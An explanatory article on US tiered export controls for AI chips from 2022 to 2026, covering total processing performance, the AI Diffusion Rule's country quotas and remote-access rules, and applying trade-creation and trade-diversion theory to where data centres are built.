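# Tiered access to AI chips and the shift of AI development to third countries

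## AI chips, export licences and who controls them

Tiered access to AI chips is a policy under which a government sorts foreign buyers of advanced AI processors into classes. Some can buy freely, some under conditions, and some not at all. The United States has had some form of this policy since October 2022. It started with controls aimed mainly at China, published a worldwide three-tier scheme in January 2025, dropped it four months later, and has since relied on bilateral deals and on rules based on who owns the buyer.

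Export controls on AI chips affect more than the buyers they exclude. A company that cannot import chips into its own country may rent them in another, and a government that dislikes the terms it is offered may look for a different supplier. Economists have for decades studied similar responses to trade agreements, which also favour some partners over others.

### Why frontier training needs large clusters

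Computing power, or compute, is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. During training, the stage of development that uses the most compute, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, by running enormous amounts of data through it. A frontier training run produces a model at or near the highest capability of its time.

According to the law firm Steptoe (2025), the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100 AI chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so a single H100 would need some 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. About 13,000 of them would need 90 days at their theoretical peak, but real training runs fall well short of that peak, so a developer needs more chips or more time.

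The chips also have to work as one machine. Each holds part of the model or the data, and they exchange partial results at every step, so slow connections leave expensive processors idle. Clusters therefore usually sit in one large data centre (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at roughly six months. According to the same paper, strong models could become less dependent on large clusters if training is spread over several sites or algorithms get more from each operation.

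Sastry and colleagues point out that specialised models have achieved impressive results in some fields with far less compute than frontier models use, so controls on large clusters affect frontier developers but hardly affect teams building narrow tools. Running a finished model for millions of users also takes chips, often the same ones used for training, and a data centre can switch between the two.

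### A supply chain of a few firms

Governments can control AI chips more easily than data or algorithms, because data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to hand over. Sastry and colleagues call this property excludability, and note that a few firms dominate several steps of chip production. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML in the Netherlands supplies commercially. South Korean companies make most of the stacked memory that sits beside the processor.

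Most of the chips whose sale the United States regulates are made in other countries. Its leverage over them comes from chip design, design software and the US-made tools in foreign factories, and its regulations turn that leverage into legal power. Ansari thinks the concentration is temporary and that the period in which anyone can govern AI through hardware is getting shorter.

### How US law reaches a chip made abroad

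The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations. According to its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover everything located in the United States, US-origin goods wherever they are, and foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled US content (usually 25 per cent by value, but 10 per cent for a few destinations and no minimum for some items).

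The foreign direct product rule goes further. It covers goods that a foreign company makes abroad, even with no American parts, if American technology was used to produce them. A chip qualifies if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, such as a program for laying out circuits, or if it comes from a plant where even one essential piece of equipment, including testing machines, is itself the product of US technology or software. In the version for advanced computing, the item must also appear on the US control list as an advanced chip or a computer that contains one, and the seller must know where it is going. The destination requirement excludes almost nothing, since it covers "any location worldwide".

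Suppose a Taiwanese foundry uses American tools to make an AI chip, another Taiwanese firm builds the chip into a server, and a data centre in Thailand buys the server. Neither the chip nor the server enters the United States, but US export regulations cover the chip because of the tools used to make it, and they still cover the server when it is shipped to Thailand. Whether the sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. The interim rule of November 2026 rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept this worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

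Japan also put advanced chipmaking equipment on its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September 2024. US regulations exempt some of that equipment if the exporting country already controls it.

### Licences, exceptions and country groups

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given destination, user or use. The US licence requirement applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single foreign country.

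A licence exception lets exporters who meet its conditions ship without applying for a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, widened the controls on chips but added exceptions for favoured destinations. One of these, for chips and related items being manufactured, is still in force.

If no licence exception covers an export, the exporter applies for a licence, and a published review policy sets officials' starting point. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Case-by-case review has no presumption either way. Approval is still possible under a presumption of denial, but in practice the policy works much like a ban because a company planning a data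 centre cannot wait to find out whether it will get a licence.

Most applications to export advanced chips to China still face a presumption of denial, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes, but since January 2026 officials have reviewed some less powerful chips case by case when they ship from the United States. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that its maker ships to customers in the United States, according to the rule in the Federal Register (2026).

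Licensing rules depend partly on the destination's country group, which the Bureau of Industry and Security lists in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Groups A:1 to A:4 are based on membership of four international arrangements against the spread of weapons. Group A:5 is the US government's own list of favoured partners, including Australia, Canada, France and Germany, which get the most generous licence exceptions. The D groups cover destinations of concern, with D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. A country can be in several D groups, as China is. D:5 matters most for AI chips. The rules nearly always name Macau alongside it and treat Hong Kong as part of China.

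These lists change. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) took Cambodia out of D:5 in February 2026, after the United States lifted its arms embargo on the country. In July the United Arab Emirates left D:4 and D:3, the group for chemical and biological weapons (Global Sanctions, *US eases UAE export controls*, 2026), and joined A:5 the same day. But membership of A:5 does not settle how a country may buy AI chips, because there is a carve-out for advanced computing (Squire Patton Boggs, *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, 2026).

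A company also needs a licence for advanced chips, wherever it operates, if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needs one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance in May that this requirement is older than the AI Diffusion Rule and had stayed in force after the government stopped enforcing that rule.

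### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

Regulators needed a measure of computing power that they could apply to any chip and add up over a building. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made total processing performance, or TPP, that measure:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The regulation calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all its processing units. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third) in trillions per second. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the number of bits used to store each number. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest that any of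 them gives.

For the H100, Nvidia's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for the SXM version, the one for large servers. An asterisk marks that figure as the speed with sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. The regulation counts the speed without the shortcut, which is half:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The 16-bit figure gives the same TPP. It is 1,979 with sparsity and 989.5 without, and 989.5 × 16 is 15,832. The plug-in card version of the H100 is slower, with a TPP of 12,104. Under the 2023 rule, a TPP of 4,800 was enough to put a chip in the strictest category, and the server version has more than three times that.

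An exporter who applies for a licence adds up the TPP of every chip in the shipment, under the application rules that CustomsMobile reproduces. The sum turns legal thresholds into numbers of chips and back:

| Figure | TPP | H100 chips (server version) |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 15,832 | 1 |
| Per-chip ceiling for case-by-case review of sales to China, January 2026 | 21,000 | 1.3 |
| Data-centre threshold for remote access, November 2026 | 12 million | about 758 |
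| Licence-free allowance per company, AI Diffusion Rule | about 27 million | 1,700 |
| Middle-tier country quota, AI Diffusion Rule | about 792 million | 50,000 |

Newer chips have a higher TPP, so a fixed threshold allows fewer of them each year. A data centre with 12 million TPP, running continuously at its peak, would need a little over four years to perform 10^26 operations and about five months to perform 10^25. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. Both times are lower bounds, because no cluster runs at its peak for months.

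### Shipping, renting and two meanings of "diversion"

Developers can use AI chips without possessing them by renting computing time from cloud companies. A customer in Shanghai can train a model on servers in Malaysia and download the weights afterwards, without the chips leaving Malaysia. For the developer, the result is much the same as owning the hardware, except that they pay rent and the provider could cut off their access.

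Export controls developed around goods that cross borders. Licences apply to exports, re-exports and transfers, and a customer who logs in from abroad moves no hardware. Ansari observes that chip controls rest on the assumption that a government can stop restricted parties from getting equivalent compute through the cloud, but the controls themselves do not provide this ability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the interim rule of November 2026 as a way to bring the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipment. ("Super intelligence" there means AI; an executive order changed the official term.) The new requirement still applies to the hardware. An exporter needs a licence when it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that rents significant compute to companies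 from D:5 countries or Macau.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes five countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Export officials use "diversion" to mean illicit re-export, in which someone buys a chip lawfully in one country and sends it on to a forbidden user or destination. The word causes confusion because economists use "trade diversion" to mean something lawful, in which preferential rules lead a buyer to switch from the cheapest supplier to a more expensive one.

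If Washington tightens licensing for a country to stop illicit re-export, a cloud company may build its next data centre in a more expensive place that the rule treats better. This is the investment counterpart of trade diversion. An official could consider that outcome a success while an economist considered it a cost.

### Main steps, October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: first broad US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
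- 25 October 2023: publication of the rule that rebuilt the chip controls around TPP.
- October 2024: a pre-approval scheme for foreign data centres, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024).
- 5 December 2024: wider reach over foreign-made chipmaking equipment and new memory controls, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).
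- 15 January 2025: publication of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 16 January 2025: new checks for chip factories and packagers, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
- April 2025: licence requirement for sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits.
- May 2025: announcement that the government would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
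- November 2025: one-year suspension, by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), of a rule extending restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates.
- 15 January 2026: case-by-case review for some chip exports to China and Macau.
- 31 May 2026: guidance that the ownership test for D:5 companies still applies abroad.
- 10 July 2026: move of the United Arab Emirates into A:5, in a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026).
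- 19 November 2026: interim rule on remote access and five further countries, with the formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule.

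## Trade creation and trade diversion, applied to chip access

Economists first studied unequal access in customs unions, whose members drop tariffs on each other's goods and charge a common tariff on everyone else's. In *The Customs Union Issue* (1950), Jacob Viner showed that cutting tariffs for one partner alone can move production to a more expensive place, so not every tariff cut brings the world closer to free trade. The book is still the classic in its field, according to *Contextual History, Practitioner History, and Classic Status* (2013), although the economists who use it have often misread it.

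### Viner's argument in numbers

Suppose a good costs 150 to make at home, 120 in a partner country and 100 in an outside country. The home government charges the same percentage tariff on all imports, then signs a deal that exempts the partner.

| | Cost of making it | Price, 30% tariff | Price, 30% tariff and deal | Price, 60% tariff | Price, 60% tariff and deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
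| Partner | 120 | 156 | 120 | 192 | 120 |
| Outsider | 100 | 130 | 130 | 160 | 160 |
| Buyer chooses | | Outsider | Partner | Home | Partner |

With a 30 per cent tariff, the buyer pays 130 for the outsider's product, of which 100 goes abroad and 30 goes to the home government as tax. After the deal, the buyer switches to the partner and pays 120, and the government collects nothing. The buyer has gained 10 and the government has lost 30, so the country is 20 worse off. That 20 covers the partner's higher production costs, so it is not a gain to anyone. Viner called this switch to a less efficient supplier trade diversion.

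With a 60 per cent tariff, the buyer chose the home product at 150. The same deal moves the purchase to the partner at 120 and saves 30 in resources, which is trade creation. The outsider could still make the good for 100, but Panagariya notes in *Preferential Trade Liberalization*, a survey of the theory, that Viner thought a free trader should approve of the change as a step in the right direction.

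The buyer pays less whether a deal creates trade or diverts it, so a lower price does not show which has happened. That depends on where the buyer would have bought without the deal, which in turn depends on the height of the tariff. Since a customs union usually creates trade in some goods and diverts it in others, Viner concluded that one cannot tell from theory alone whether it helps.

By the rough tests in the textbook chapter *Preferential Arrangements and Regional Issues in Trade Policy*, trade creation is more likely when the members' earlier tariffs were high, when each member makes cheaply what the other had protected, and when the union is large enough to include the most efficient producers.

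### What later economists added

James Meade pointed out in 1955 that the effect of a customs union depends on the change in cost per unit as well as the volume of trade. If a union diverts 1,000 units at an extra cost of 1 each, it loses 1,000. If it also creates trade in 50 units at a saving of 30 each, it saves 1,500, for a net gain of 500.

Viner's example also assumes that buyers want the same quantity at any price. Franz Gehrels and Richard Lipsey dropped that assumption and found that a union can raise welfare even if it only diverts trade, because a lower price lets people buy more. In the 30 per cent case, with 100 units bought before the deal and a straight-line demand curve, switching to the partner wastes 20 × 100 = 2,000. The price falls by 10, so each extra unit brings an average gain of 5, and 400 extra units would make up the loss. If the partner's cost were 105, the waste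 would be only 500 and the average gain 12.5, so 40 extra units would be enough. Trade diversion therefore does little harm when the partner is almost as cheap as the outsider.

Lipsey also used a model of Meade's with three goods to ask how far a preference should go. Call the tariff on the partner's good t₂ and the tariff on the outsider's good t₃. As t₂ falls, imports of the partner's good change by dM₂ and imports of the outsider's good by dM₃. The change in welfare is

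t₂ × dM₂ + t₃ × dM₃

The tariffs appear as weights because each one measures how much more buyers value one more unit than the country pays for it. Suppose both tariffs start at 0.3, imports of the partner's good rise by 10 and imports of the outsider's good fall by 8. The gain is 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6. Once t₂, the tariff on the partner's good, has fallen to 0.1, the same changes in trade produce a loss, 1.0 − 2.4 = −1.4. If buyers treat the goods as substitutes, a small preference helps, but a complete exemption may leave the country worse off than no preference.

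Murray Kemp and Henry Wan proved in *An elementary proposition concerning the formation of customs unions* (1976) that countries can form a customs union without harming outsiders. The members remove all barriers between themselves and set the common tariff at whatever level keeps their trade with the rest of the world unchanged, rather than fixing the tariff and letting that trade adjust. Outsiders lose nothing, and the members as a group can only gain, though some may need compensation from the others. The theorem does not predict that governments will form such a union.

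The weak point of the Kemp/Wan theorem is that outsiders may respond to the union. Richardson (1995), in *On the Interpretation of the Kemp/Wan Theorem*, gave an example in which a union cannot improve its members' joint welfare because non-members set their own tariffs optimally against it. Kemp and Shimomura (2001), in *A Second Elementary Proposition Concerning the Formation of Customs Unions*, showed that the theorem's original conclusions can hold even when some outsiders set tariffs this way.

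### From goods to investment

A data centre is an investment, so the closest precedent is research on where companies build. In *Investment Creation and Investment Diversion*, Baldwin, Forslid and Haaland studied the European Union's Single Market programme, which removed many barriers between members around 1992. Neighbouring countries in the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), such as Norway and Switzerland, were at first outside it.

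Removing trade barriers among members of a market shifts the production of traded goods towards them. Those industries use a lot of capital, so the return on capital rises inside the market and falls outside, and investment follows. In simulations by Baldwin and colleagues, EFTA's capital stock fell modestly when it was excluded from the market and rose by almost 5 per cent when it was included. The gap in real income between the two cases was 5.5 per cent of EFTA's GDP. These are model estimates, and Baldwin and colleagues call their evidence that investment actually moved "suggestive, but not conclusive".

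Neary's *Foreign Direct Investment and the Single Market* explains why an outside company might build inside a trade bloc. One motive is to avoid the external tariff. Another is to use a single plant as an export platform for the whole bloc, which becomes more attractive as internal barriers fall. A country with easy access to chips could become a similar platform, with one large site selling computing time far beyond its borders.

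### When the seller's government discriminates

In Viner's example the importing government favours some suppliers, whereas under chip controls the exporting government favours some buyers, mainly through licences.

A tariff moves money from the buyer to the government, but a licence requirement usually raises no revenue. Part of its burden uses up real resources, such as lawyers' time or the interest on a half-finished building while an application waits. The rest becomes scarcity profit for whoever can supply the chips. In *The economics of compute export controls*, Hwang (2026) argues that a larger price gap creates a stronger incentive to get round the restriction, and that smugglers and intermediaries collect the profit. Hwang, an economist in the Canadian government, therefore prefers charges to bans. But he considers the White House's proposed 25 per cent surcharge on some chip sales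 to China much too small, because buyers in restricted markets will pay premiums of several hundred per cent.

The loss also falls on different people in the two cases. In Viner's example, the country that grants the preference loses 20. When the United States exempts a favoured country from licensing, the cloud companies that build there and their customers pay for the more expensive site, and the loss does not appear in any government's accounts.

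Panagariya describes another effect, when the partner can supply only part of the market. Outsiders still supply the rest, so the price does not fall, and the partner's exporters receive the tariff revenue that the home government gave up. Something similar would happen in a favoured country with few spare grid connections. Companies would compete for the connections, and landowners, utilities or the host government would collect much of the value of the exemption.

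Trade partners write their preferences into agreements, while the United States can change a chip exemption on its own. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the end of the AI Diffusion Rule left its legal basis intact, so a later government could bring back similar restrictions. A company planning a data centre has to count this risk as part of the burden.

### A data centre in three countries

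Suppose a company needs one data centre and can use it from anywhere. A site costs 1.00 a year in country A, 0.95 in country B and 0.90 in country C. Country A has unrestricted access to chips, but chips for B or C need a licence, which adds a burden. The exporting government then signs a deal that removes the burden for B.

| | A | B | C | Company builds in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost before any burden | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | |
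| Burden 0.12, no deal | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.02 | A |
| Burden 0.12, deal with B | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.02 | B |
| Burden 0.06, no deal | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.96 | C |
| Burden 0.06, deal with B | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 | B |

Under the heavier burden, the deal moves the site from A to B and saves 0.05 a year, which is the investment version of trade creation. Under the lighter burden, the deal moves the site from C to B, where running it costs 0.05 more. This is investment diversion, even though the company chose B freely and pays 0.01 less than before.

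If the burden is below 0.05, the company builds in C with or without the deal. Between 0.05 and 0.10, the deal causes investment diversion. Above 0.10, the deal moves the site out of A and saves resources. Deals that remove severe restrictions are therefore more likely to save resources than deals that remove mild ones.

The example so far treats the burden as a transfer, like a tariff. If all of it were wasted effort, the real cost of a site in C would be 0.96, and moving to B would save 0.01. The move breaks even when five-sixths of the burden is waste. Classifying a chip deal properly therefore requires knowing how much of the licensing burden is delay and paperwork and how much is scarcity profit.

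Suppose the authorities in B check less carefully how people use the chips or whether the models trained there are safe. The public bears the resulting risk, so the company ignores it and still builds in B. If the risk is worth 0.07 a year, the true cost in B is 1.02. In the first case, the saving of 0.05 becomes a loss of 0.02. In the second case, the loss grows from 0.05 to 0.12, unless oversight in C is weaker still. If the risk in C is worth 0.15, the true cost there is 1.05, and moving the site from C to B saves 0.03. Judging a deal only by building and running costs can therefore make it look better or worse than it is.

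The harm from weak oversight also depends on who runs the site. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025) reviews 775 data centres outside the United States and finds that US companies operate 48 per cent of them by value. US authorities could try to claim jurisdiction through those operators, but they would probably have to negotiate with the host countries.

### How small the cost differences are

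The cost gaps in the example are roughly realistic. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank paper, models trade in AI computing among 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent. Hardware accounts for most of the cost and sells at world prices, so cheap electricity makes little difference. Regulation, financing or a lack of trust can easily cancel the advantage, and in the model they eliminate nearly all exports from developing countries to rich ones. Several inputs are estimates, including the index of grid reliability, as the *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) shows. But the broad result depends only on hardware being expensive and selling at a single world price. Lokshin concludes that computing is the tradable sector "most sensitive to small policy frictions". A licensing burden that adds a few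 per cent to costs could therefore decide where a company builds.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) also finds that energy prices are secondary. In its financial model of data centres, returns depend more on how quickly a site gets power than on energy costs or tax breaks. If so, a six-month delay in getting a licence may cost more than a fee, because expensive equipment earns nothing while it sits idle.

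### Why a fixed supply leaves little trade creation

Viner's example assumes that the partner can make as much of the good as anyone orders, at a constant cost. This does not hold for advanced chips in the short run, because factories can make only so many in a year and demand exceeds supply. A chip that goes to country B is therefore one that some other buyer does not get.

Suppose factories make 100,000 chips in a year and an exemption lets B buy 10,000 more of them. B gains a new industry, but the world still has 100,000 chips. The world gains only the difference in the cost of housing and powering those 10,000 chips, plus any benefit from putting them to a more valuable use. This cost difference is small because the chips themselves cost the same everywhere.

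The US government also treats supply as limited. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the January 2026 policy requires companies that want to sell certain chips to China to certify that the sales will not materially delay US orders or divert foundry capacity from US customers. Those conditions would make little sense if manufacturers could simply produce more.

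A fixed supply is also a problem for the Kemp-Wan approach, which for chips would mean giving the favoured country more while keeping everyone else's shipments the same. If the total cannot grow, the exporting government can keep shipments to other countries unchanged only by taking the extra chips from domestic buyers.

There is an exception when chips sit idle for lack of electricity. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity will still face delays in getting a grid connection by 2030, even if energy systems adapt. If a favoured country can plug chips in a year sooner, the world gains a year of computing. Over several years, higher demand can also fund new factories. These gains come from power and manufacturing capacity, so an exemption contributes only if it sends chips to a place with spare power or raises total orders.

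### Three effects to look for

Unequal access to chips can change where companies build, what they buy and how they get around the rules, and each of these changes has a counterpart in trade theory.

- Investment diversion happens when a preference moves a data centre away from the site that would be cheapest under equal access. A building boom in a favoured country is not enough to show it, since the boom might have happened anyway. The evidence has to include a cheaper site that lost the project because of the rules.
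- Supplier diversion happens when a restriction on one supplier's chips leads a buyer to another supplier whose chips cost more for the same work. The price of a single chip is a poor guide, because a cheap chip may need more electricity, more engineers or more copies of itself.
- Trade deflection happens when someone without a preference gets its benefits by routing goods or work through a country that has one. In a free trade area without safeguards, Panagariya notes, all imports would enter through the member with the lowest tariff. Rules of origin prevent this by requiring proof that a member country made the product.

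For chips, trade deflection includes illicit re-export, which needs forged paperwork or a dishonest buyer, and the lawful rental of computing time, which needs only a contract and a network connection.

### Where the analogy strains

If the cheapest site is in a country where the chips might reach a foreign army, an extra 0.05 a year could be a reasonable price for avoiding it. Trade theory can allow for such aims. Panagariya cites a proof by Pravin Krishna and Jagdish Bhagwati that countries with non-economic objectives can still form a union that leaves them jointly better off, provided they pursue those objectives through suitable taxes and subsidies. An economist can therefore estimate what the security gain costs and ask whether a cheaper rule would achieve as much. Whether the gain is worth the cost and who pays are separate questions. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism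 and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, notes that trade agreements allow exceptions for national security, but suggests that US limits on China's access to chips could count as a policy that benefits one country at another's expense.

The market for AI chips is also far from Viner's model, in which many producers compete and price equals cost. When one seller dominates, the price difference between two chips can understate the resources wasted by switching. Suppose, for illustration, that a leading chip costs 40 to make and sells for 100, and that a rival's equivalent costs 70 to make and sells for 110. A buyer who has to switch pays only 10 more, but the world uses 30 more in resources, and the leading company loses 60 in profit.

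Dominance also limits how many buyers can switch. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the United States and the allies that make advanced chips have little reason to supply a country that wants to become a haven for unregulated computing. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, likewise thinks the controls' success depends on the structure of global supply. But dominance may not last. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that Chinese suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Customs union theory assumes that other producers already exist, but here the restriction may help create them, which a calculation based on today's costs would miss.

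The last difference is that chips can be used remotely. A rule of origin depends on where a product was made, which customs officers can check at the border, but they have nothing to check when a customer rents chips over a network. Lawfare reports that leading Chinese AI companies have used the cloud to access billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips, helped by the decision to scrap the worldwide US chip rule.

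Distance hardly limits remote use of data centres. In *Moving bits instead of watts*, halving the permitted delay between user and data centre from 100 to 50 milliseconds raises the share of capacity still waiting for power by only about 3 per cent. Training is even less sensitive to delay because no user is waiting for a reply. The computing equivalent of a rule of origin therefore has to be based on who the customer is and who owns it, and a preference for a country becomes a preference for everyone its data centres accept as customers.

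### Estimates for AI chips

There appears to be no published estimate of investment diversion, supplier diversion or trade deflection for AI chips specifically. The closest studies measure related effects. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, converts the effects of US controls on trade with China into equivalent export taxes, but its customs categories cover broad classes of chips and equipment and don't show where data centres go. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, models the revenue and research spending that US chipmakers would lose without Chinese customers. Lokshin's model covers the location of computing and could be the basis for an estimate if someone added the licensing rules for each country.

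Hwang writes that the effects on cloud prices in Southeast Asia and on the global distribution of AI capacity "remain largely unquantified". He wants governments to build accounts of computing capacity like those they keep for trade, and models that trace the effects of a chip restriction through cloud companies to their customers. A commenter on the essay doubted that such models are feasible yet, because outsiders know little about which Chinese companies rent which chips, how readily buyers switch suppliers, or how many chips are smuggled.

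## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and its country quotas

The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced AI chips companies could send to the middle group. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The quotas never took effect, so most claims about their impact on trade and investment are predictions.

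Before 2025, exporters needed a licence for advanced chips mainly when they shipped to China, other embargoed countries, the Gulf or Central Asia, or when the buyer's parent company was in an embargoed country. A data centre in Malaysia without such a parent could generally import any number of chips without a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement to the whole world but exempted most transactions. Officials reasoned that frontier training needs large clusters, so they placed few restrictions on small purchases and tried to control where the large clusters went.

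### The questions an exporter had to ask

1. Does the rule cover the chip? It covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 that pack their performance into a small area. Graphics cards that nobody designed or marketed for data centres had a separate exception for all countries outside the embargoed group.
2. Is the destination, the buyer or the buyer's ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau? If so, officials presumed denial, as they had before.
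3. Are the buyer and its parent both in the favoured group? If so, the exporter needed no licence, only a certificate from the buyer.
4. Is the buyer a certified data-centre operator? If so, the chips counted towards the operator's own limits.
5. Is the order small? A company could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or 1,699 H100s.
6. Does the national quota have room? Each middle-group country had 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. Officials presumed approval up to that limit and refused licences beyond it.

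The favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose places that had measures against illicit re-export and whose companies were likely to use AI in line with US security interests. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the middle group included India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland as well as Yemen. It also included Poland and the Baltic states, although they are NATO members.

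Being located in a favoured country did not by itself qualify a buyer for the exception. The German subsidiary of an Indian company, for example, could not use it. Buyers that qualified had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies headquartered outside the favoured countries, or rent those companies enough capacity to train the most advanced models.

According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), small orders made up the overwhelming majority of chip orders and did not count towards the national quota. The annual limit on this exception applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries. The exception did not cover purchases through distributors.

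Every middle-group country had the same national quota, whatever its size. The quota limited the number of chips installed under licences, so a country could install more when chips failed or left the country. Chips that only passed through a factory or warehouse did not count. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could have its quota doubled, but no government was on the list when the rule came out.

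### Certified operators and the duty to build at home

Companies from the favoured group could apply for universal certification, which let them build data centres in any country outside the embargoed group. In return, they agreed to put no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power, measured in TPP, outside the favoured group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

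Companies from anywhere outside the embargoed group could apply for national certification, one country at a time. Each certified company received a ceiling of its own, which rose over time:

| Limit in one middle-group country | Million TPP | H100 chips (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Certified company, first quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Certified company, fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
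| Certified company, fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| Certified company, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |
| All uncertified buyers together, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the company ceilings about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The ceilings were to rise eightfold in two years, while the national quota stayed flat. The quota was initially larger than one certified company's ceiling, but by 2027 it would have been less than a sixth of that ceiling.

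Certification came with 19 requirements. Operators had to meet the security standard that US agencies set for their most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, pay for an outside audit every year, vet staff with access to the data centre and report their chips twice a year. They also had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. The guidelines required an arrangement between the operator's government and the US government for national certification, although under the application procedure officials could choose whether to seek one.

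Certified operators needed separate permission to train a model above the rule's computing threshold outside the favoured group of countries, or to rent out capacity for such training to companies headquartered outside the group. They could run finished models for customers without restriction.

### The control on model weights

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models, meaning models with unpublished weights, if training had used 10^26 operations or more. Licence applications for the favoured group carried a presumption of approval, and all others a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it was stricter with weights than with chips because weights are easy to copy and a single leak could give an adversary permanent use of a model.

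The requirement covered weights that a foreign company produced abroad if it had trained the model on chips subject to US export regulations. Companies from the favoured group could still store weights in a middle-group country if the site met the security requirements.

The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best published model, because stealing one would bring little benefit when a better model was freely available. The threshold for control would therefore have risen as published models improved. In January 2025, officials knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

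CSIS saw a perverse incentive in this exemption. A developer in a middle-group country could escape the control by publishing its weights, which would also make them available to China.

### A 100,000-chip cluster in a middle-group country

Suppose a company plans a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Malaysia at the end of 2025. At 15,832 TPP per chip, the cluster has a TPP of 1,583 million, about twice the national quota.

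| Route | H100s allowed in Malaysia | Enough for the cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 1,699 per company a year | No |
| Licence under the national quota | 49,898 until the end of 2027 | No |
| Licence under a doubled quota | 99,797 until the end of 2027 | 203 chips short |
| National certification | 99,955 at the end of 2025, 119,946 from January 2026 | Yes, from January 2026 |
| Universal certification | 7 per cent of the company's worldwide total | Only for a very large operator |

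The near misses come from rounding in the official figures, and a company would have ordered slightly fewer chips. The doubled quota has a bigger drawback because one cluster would use up the country's whole allowance for three years, and Malaysia would first have to reach an agreement with Washington.

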